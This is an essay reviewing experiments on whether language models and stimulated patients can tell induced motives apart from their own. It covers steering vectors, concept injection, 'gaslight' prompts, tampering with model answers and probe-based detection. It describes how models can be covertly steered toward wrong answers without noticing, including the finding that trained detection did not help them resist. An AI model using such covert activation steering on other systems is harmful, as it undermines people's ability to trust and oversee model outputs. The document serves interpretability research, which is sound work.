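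Nahum and colleagues also changed the models' motivation by adding a sentence to the prompt. A promised reward of $1,000 made the models report more motivation and choose the task more often, and a statement that their effort would make no difference had the opposite effects. The reports and choices changed together, as they should if both reflect the same motive. But the cause was written in the prompt, so the models could identify it without introspection.

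Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared models' ratings of their own states with internal measurements. They followed eight open models through 100 conversations each and tracked wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity with probes, which are directions in a model's activations that separate two opposite states. After each response, they asked the model to rate one of these states from 0 to 9. Over ten turns, the ratings of interest rose while the interest probe's readings fell.

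Even where a rating and its probe were clearly related, the probe's value before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in the rating, while its value after the question explained 13.6%. The question typically moved the probe's value by about three standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous response moved it just as far. A rating may therefore partly reflect a state that the question produced.

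Adding a probe's direction to the activations shifted the matching rating by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average, so the models seem to use these directions when they answer. But a rating was usually linked to another state's probe at least as strongly as to its own, so a model that rated its interest highly might have been happy or focused instead. This may not apply to every report of a motive, but it is a reason to trust a model's choices more than its ratings.

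### Detection without resistance

A model that could tell it was being steered might be able to correct for the influence. Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven open models to detect steering and name the injected concept, using 500 concepts for training and 121 others for testing. Qwen 2.5 32B performed best. Its detection rate rose from 7.9% to 95.5% after training, with no false positives, and it named the right concept in 71.2% of trials.

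They then asked five of the models 150 factual questions while adding vectors that pushed them toward a particular wrong answer. The training made all five more likely to give that answer. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the steering succeeded in 21.2% of trials before training and 34.8% after. In Gemma 2 9B, which detected 90.8% of injections after training, the success rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%.

Part of the increase comes from how the experiment counts successful steering. Strong steering often makes an untrained model produce garbled text, which counts as failed steering. The trained models stayed fluent under the same vectors, but they disproportionately gave the wrong answers that the vectors promoted. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the vectors influenced the trained models more strongly, but there is no sign that detecting the vectors helped the models resist them.

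Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that the signal behind the report does not affect the computation that produces the answer. Patient 07, who set off on foot to reach her husband, was similar in that knowing the cause of her urge did not help her resist it. But the models had only learned to report a vector, so the experiment does not show whether they could also learn to counteract one.

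## Whether either can tell an induced motive from its own

The models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained to detect steering only had to tell whether a vector had been added. Most experiments with patients similarly compare real stimulation with sham stimulation. Telling an induced motive from an ordinary one is harder, because a motive is present in both cases.

### The missing test

To test whether a person or a model can tell an induced motive from its own, researchers would need to mix three kinds of trial in random order: trials in which they induce a motive, trials in which a motive of similar strength arises naturally, and sham trials with no particular motive. After each trial, the subject would say whether it had a motive and, if so, would have to choose between "induced" and "my own". Neither the subject nor the questioner would know which kind of trial it was.

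Desmurget's patients wanted to move a foot or lick their lips when current reached the parietal cortex. A team could evoke such a wish in some trials, wait for the patient to feel like moving in others, and compare only wishes that the patient rated as equally strong. Berg and Kaiser's zone experiment already has most of what a similar test of a model would need. OLMo sometimes preferred a zone without any steering, and the hidden vector could produce a preference of the same size without changing the text, but nobody asked the model which preferences came from the vector.

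The score depends heavily on whether the team compares induced wants with shams or with ordinary wants. Suppose a patient blames the current for 80% of induced wants, 80% of ordinary wants and 2% of shams. Her d′ is 2.9 against shams, which looks excellent, but 0 against ordinary wants, because she blames the current for any want she notices.

A variant of the test would give the subject one induced want and one ordinary want and ask which was induced. A general tendency to attribute wants to the intervention wouldn't help the subject choose between them, just as a bias toward answering "yes" doesn't help a model identify which sentence was disturbed.

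### Models that mistake the source

Lindsey tested whether models confuse injected thoughts with text. He showed a model a sentence and added the vector for an unrelated word, such as "bread", while the model read it. Then he either asked what word the model was thinking about or asked it to repeat the sentence. A grading model matched each answer to the first question with one of ten words, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. All the Claude models performed both tasks well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best.

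The vector therefore didn't simply make the models read "bread" on the page. But each question specified whether to report a thought or the text, so the models didn't have to identify where "bread" came from. The Opus models also did much worse when Lindsey removed the instruction "Answer immediately". He treats the experiment only as proof that the ability exists.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether models can tell an injected concept from one suggested by the prompt. They point out that in Lindsey's main experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. So they added "gaslight" trials, which leave the activations unaltered but push a concept through the prompt, with lines such as "You can't stop thinking about" followed by a word. When Gemma 3 27B could answer only "injection" or "no injection",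 it reported an injection in 48.5% of the gaslight trials and in 10.9% of the real injection trials. It never reported one in ordinary control trials, so without the gaslight trials it would have seemed able to detect injections, though it missed most of them.

Gemma had no good answer available, since the prompt had in fact pushed a concept on it. The researchers therefore added "prompt manipulation" as a third option, but the models still failed to separate the two causes reliably. In one version, Llama 3.1 70B labeled real injections "injection" 40.2% of the time and "prompt manipulation" 37.6% of the time. For gaslight trials, the figures were 17.3% and 27.7%. Among answers that claimed either cause, it chose "injection" for 52% of the real injections and 38% of the gaslight trials. This gives a d′ of about 0.3, only slightly better than chance, even though the gaslighting was written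 in the prompt just above the question.

The choice of layer may have made the task harder for the models. Singh and colleagues injected vectors at the layer where each model detected them most accurately, which in their main comparison was layer 2 of 80 for Llama 70B. A vector added that early passes through almost the whole model, much as a change in wording does. A vector added two thirds of the way through might be easier to tell from a change in the prompt.

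*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) used images to test source attribution in vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. Each model had to report what it saw, whether someone had injected a thought, and what the thought was. Gemma 3 27B did best of the six models. When given a blank grey picture, it named the injected concept as a thought, without also reporting that it saw it, in 34.7% of trials. It reported an injection in only 3 of 972 trials without one.

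The prompt included a sentence explaining that an injected thought is separate from the picture. When the researchers removed that sentence, correct reports fell from 34.7% to 10.0%, and the share of trials in which Gemma claimed to see the concept rose from 23% to 65%. Gemma more often attributed the same injection to the picture. Asking about the injection before asking about the picture reduced correct reports to zero, even with the sentence included.

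A reworded prompt led to a mistake that is more relevant to motives. With nothing injected, Gemma claimed an injected thought for 93% of the pictures of objects. The "thoughts" were its own associations, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. This is about as close as these experiments come to testing whether a model recognises something it produced itself. However, Gemma may have made these associations only because the prompt had a blank to fill in with a thought.

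Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also injected vectors where the model processes the picture. Random vectors led to injection reports in up to 46% of trials. When the vector instead represented a visible object, Gemma claimed to see the object in nearly half of the trials and reported an injection in at most 2%. Content that suited its place thus passed as normal, and an induced motive that suits the situation might too.

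Models also tend to miss tampering with their own writing. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) changed models' answers while the models were writing them. In all 19 models, the probabilities for the following words showed that the change was unexpected, but almost no model reported tampering. Models that mentioned a problem blamed a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question.

### Information that the models don't report

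The activations may still contain the information despite these failures. Ferrara paired each altered run with a sham run on the same benchmark question and compared how strongly the model reported a change. AUROC is the chance that an altered run gets a stronger report than a sham run, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.5. Over 11,216 pairs from eight open models, the AUROC was 0.5007.

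Ferrara then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the activations of two of the models. It identified altered runs with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in the other, where guessing would give 50%. A model fine-tuned to report such changes correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 shams, even though the directions used were not in its training data. Qwen2.5-7B's yes/no answer never varied, but its stated confidence was lower after an intervention, with an AUROC of 0.647.

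Ferrara's design includes two controls that a test of motives should borrow. The first is a random disturbance that affects the output as much as the real intervention does, so that noticing general damage doesn't count as detecting the intervention. Ferrara achieved this match in only one of the eight models. The second is an outside model that reads only the visible output, to measure how much can be inferred without access to the activations. But Ferrara's sham trials are unaltered runs, so the design still compares a change with no change.

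### Blinded tests in people

People can detect some kinds of stimulation reliably. Hiremath, Tyler-Kabara and colleagues (2017), in *Human perception of electrical stimulation on the surface of somatosensory cortex*, worked with a 24-year-old man who had a paralysed left arm. They stimulated the brain area that represents touch, mixed in sham trials, and looked for the weakest current he could detect with at least 75% accuracy. He could also distinguish between neighbouring electrodes, 4.5 millimetres apart, in three of seven pairs. But he had lost the feeling in most of that arm, so he couldn't confuse a buzz in the hand with an ordinary sensation, as a patient could confuse a stimulated wish to go for a walk with one of their own.

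Weak current in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion and memory, can change a person's later behaviour without being noticeable. In *Direct electrical stimulation of the human amygdala enhances recognition memory for objects*, Wahlstrom, Campbell and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to eight patients and followed half of the pictures with one second of current at 0.5 to 1 milliampere. The next day, the patients were better at recognising the objects followed by current than the other objects, but the current made no difference to their memory for scenes.

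In a separate blinded test with 10 real and 10 sham trials, the patients could not reliably tell which were real. The best patient reported feeling something in 30% of real trials and 10% of shams, a d′ of 0.62. So few trials can't rule out a slight ability, but Wahlstrom and colleagues note that an earlier amygdala study had the same result. No patient reported an emotional response to the stimulation during the picture task. This is good evidence that the brain can respond to current that a person doesn't detect, although the current changed the patients' memory rather than what they wanted.

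Stronger effects are obvious to the patient. *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation* describes two patients who felt euphoric when doctors stimulated the amygdala at 2 or 3 volts. One laughed and said he "could do this all day". At other settings, he described a green pasture and said he wanted to go there "so bad". He almost certainly noticed a wish that strong, but it is much less clear that he would have recognised a mild one as caused by the stimulation.

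Desmurget's patients reported mild, ordinary-sounding wishes, but nobody asked them to tell an evoked intention from a natural one. In *Free will debates*, Klemm (2010) criticises other experiments on the will for failing to control for how reliably people are aware of their own intentions, and the criticism applies here too. Daniel Wegner asked people to judge the source of an act. After a moving cursor stopped, they rated how sure they were that they had stopped it themselves, when the experimenter might have secretly done so. According to Klemm, they judged poorly. Judging the source of a wish might be harder still, because a wish has no visible result to examine.

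Clinical trials could provide more evidence, since patients in some trials guess whether their stimulation was real. *Deep brain stimulation of the ventral striatum/anterior limb of the internal capsule*, a protocol for a chronic pain trial, includes this step. After doctors adjust the stimulator, they also set it to zero for a period, so that patients are less able to compare the blinded phase with a fresh memory of stimulation. A limited search found no crossover trial of deep brain stimulation that reported patients' guesses, and no blinded test of whether patients could tell that a mood had been induced.

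Trials that stimulate from outside the skull do report participants' guesses about whether they received real or sham treatment. *A double‐blind, sham‐controlled, trial of home‐administered rhythmic 10‐Hz median nerve stimulation* tested a treatment for tics and the urge to tic in people with Tourette's syndrome. Most participants said they had no idea which they had received. Of those in the active group who guessed, 64% wrongly said they had received the sham.

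*The Role of Expectation and Beliefs*, a review, describes a study of magnetic pulses in which 55% of people who received real pulses thought they were real, as did 26% of those who received sham pulses. The review treats the 55% as chance, but the two figures together give a d′ of about 0.8, where chance would be 0. People can feel and hear such pulses, which may be how some of them could tell.

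### What a single report is worth

The d′ values below put some of these results on one scale. The two Gemma values come from Macar and colleagues' detection rates with and without an injection.

| Who judged | What they had to tell apart | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B with its refusal direction removed | Injection or nothing | 1.8 |
| Base version of Gemma 3 27B | Injection or nothing | about 0 |
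| Llama 3.1 70B, tested by Singh and colleagues | Injection or gaslighting prompt | 0.3 |
| Best patient tested by Wahlstrom and colleagues | Amygdala current or sham | 0.6 |
| People in the magnetic pulse study | Real or sham pulses | 0.8 |

These tests differ too much for a ranking, and none included a question about a motive. The value for Llama also excludes answers that reported nothing unusual. Still, the one test that required choosing between two causes gave a much lower value than Gemma's best result at telling an injection from no injection.

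Even a good d′ doesn't say how far to trust a particular report, because that also depends on how common interventions are. If p is the share of cases with an intervention, H the hit rate and F the false-positive rate, the chance that a "yes" is right is:

P(intervention | yes) = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

Opus 4.1's approximate rates are 20% hits and no false positives. At those rates, if half of 200 trials contained an injection, the model would say yes in 20 of the 100 injection trials and no in the other 80 and in all 100 shams. Every "yes" would be right, but 80 of the 180 "no" answers would be wrong. A "no" would therefore lower the chance of an injection only from 50% to 44%.

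Injections would presumably be much rarer outside the laboratory. Suppose 1% of 10,000 conversations contained one. The model would detect 20 of those 100. If its false-positive rate were 3%, which Lindsey's 100 sham trials don't rule out, it would also report an injection in 297 of the other 9,900. Only 20 of its 317 "yes" answers, or about 6%, would be correct.

If the actual false-positive rate were 0.1%, about 10 false alarms would occur, and a "yes" would be right 67% of the time. Lindsey would have needed about 3,000 sham trials without a false positive to establish a rate that low with 95% confidence.

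The false-alarm rate that matters for motives is how often a person or model mistakes its own motive for an induced one. Sham trials can't measure this if no motive is present. A patient with a stimulator has many ordinary wants in a day, so even a small tendency to attribute them to the device could produce more false alarms than correct detections.

### Warnings, baselines and duration

Experimenters usually warn both patients and models that someone may interfere with them, but the warning can affect them differently. In *Generalized learning induced by training and tDCS*, a study of weak current applied to the scalp, 31 of 36 participants in the sham group guessed that they had received real current. Participants who had received real current were no more likely to guess this. Opus 4.1 made no false reports after Lindsey's warning, and it identified injected concepts more often with the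 warning than without it. A fair comparison would give people and models the same warning, with the same stated odds of interference.

In the magnetic pulse study, participants guessed better on their second visit than on their first, perhaps because they could compare it with their memory of the first.

Lindsey's models also had a baseline of sorts, because they read the explanation before the injection began. A model steered from the first word lacks this baseline, and it can't draw on an earlier, unsteered conversation unless the prompt includes it. It may still detect that its activations differ from those it learned to process in training, which would be a baseline stored in its weights.

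Long interventions make a baseline harder to use. Patients with deep brain stimulators can no longer use the timing of an adjustment as a clue once months have passed. The laboratory experiments on models last a few turns at most, so they provide little evidence about a motive that persists through weeks of work. The missing test should therefore include interventions of different lengths. If people rely mainly on timing, their d′ should fall as the interventions get longer.

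### What counts as a model's own motive

The natural comparison for a patient is the same brain without the current, but the right comparison for a model is less obvious. Developers produced all of a model's dispositions by training, so in one sense they put every motive there, and a steering vector is only a later addition. By that standard, a model has no motives of its own to distinguish from induced ones.

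The standard would also imply that people's motives aren't their own, because people didn't choose their genes or upbringing. Calling a motive endogenous relative to a stated reference condition, such as the finished model with no added vector, is more useful. The preference for pleasant zones that OLMo acquired mostly in later training is then endogenous relative to the finished model but induced relative to the base model. The question of whether a motive is a model's own has a definite answer only after someone chooses the reference condition.

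Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 fictional people, each with random weights for features such as the price of a flat. According to Singh and colleagues, the models' descriptions of these weights correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. For choices without trained-in weights, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.40. The models could thus describe trained-in preferences and existing ones about equally well. This doesn't show whether they could tell the two apart, and it isn't clear what inside a model would mark the difference.

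Steering raises the same difficulty. Adding a vector αv to a layer's output at every token is exactly equivalent to building αv into that layer as a constant. A developer could save the vector as part of the model and delete the steering code without changing any activation or the probability of any answer. The model's reports therefore could not reveal whether the vector came from outside or was part of its weights.

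An injected vector may suit the rest of the model less well than the model's own motives do. The other layers were trained without it, so they may receive activations unlike those they learned to handle. Further training with the vector in place could remove that mismatch, much as a brain may adapt to long-term stimulation.

When a constant vector is injected into a model, the only internal clue may be a mismatch between the injected concept and the rest of the model's processing, though critics treat detecting such anomalies as a poor substitute for introspection. A mismatch is an unreliable clue to a motive's source, because an induced motive can fit well and an ordinary one can seem odd. A model that relied on it would make the same two kinds of mistake as people who accept an induced taste in music as their own or disown an obsession.

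### How good the case is for each

The best argument for models is that they can learn to make this distinction. Researchers can produce thousands of labelled examples of steered and unsteered preferences, match them for strength, and train a model to tell them apart. Ferrara's fine-tuned model learned to report alterations that untrained models missed, and Singh and colleagues accept that training could probably teach models to distinguish injections from prompt manipulation.

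There is also some evidence that a separate step between the disturbance and the answer determines whether the model reports anything at all. Zou and colleagues found that when they put the "gate" heads in their no-injection state, supplying the information about an injection's position did not restore the model's report.

However, a model can report interventions accurately without monitoring itself in any interesting sense. Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Such a rule would pass many detection tests, but it would also flag an unusually strong ordinary motive and miss a weak induced one. Training might produce a more complicated version of the same rule, tuned to the vectors in the training set. Without special training, the models tested so far often mistake the source of even simple concepts,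 so they are unlikely to do reliably better with motives.

The argument that people can tell an induced motive from their own relies on strong or sudden states. Some patients described a thought as coming from nowhere, or a desire as belonging to someone else, although the current gave them no information about where these came from. People also know a lot about what they usually want and why. If a man who has never cared for walking suddenly feels a need to go walking, he has good reason to suspect his stimulator, even if the urge feels like any other.

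That kind of reasoning works only if the want is out of character or arrives at a suspicious time. It would have given Mr. B. little reason to suspect his taste for Johnny Cash. Patients also get clues from tingling, warmth or a change in their symptoms, so a blinded test would have to match those between induced and ordinary wants. When a want is mild, lasts and makes sense in the circumstances, there is no good evidence that people can tell from the want itself that a current is producing it.
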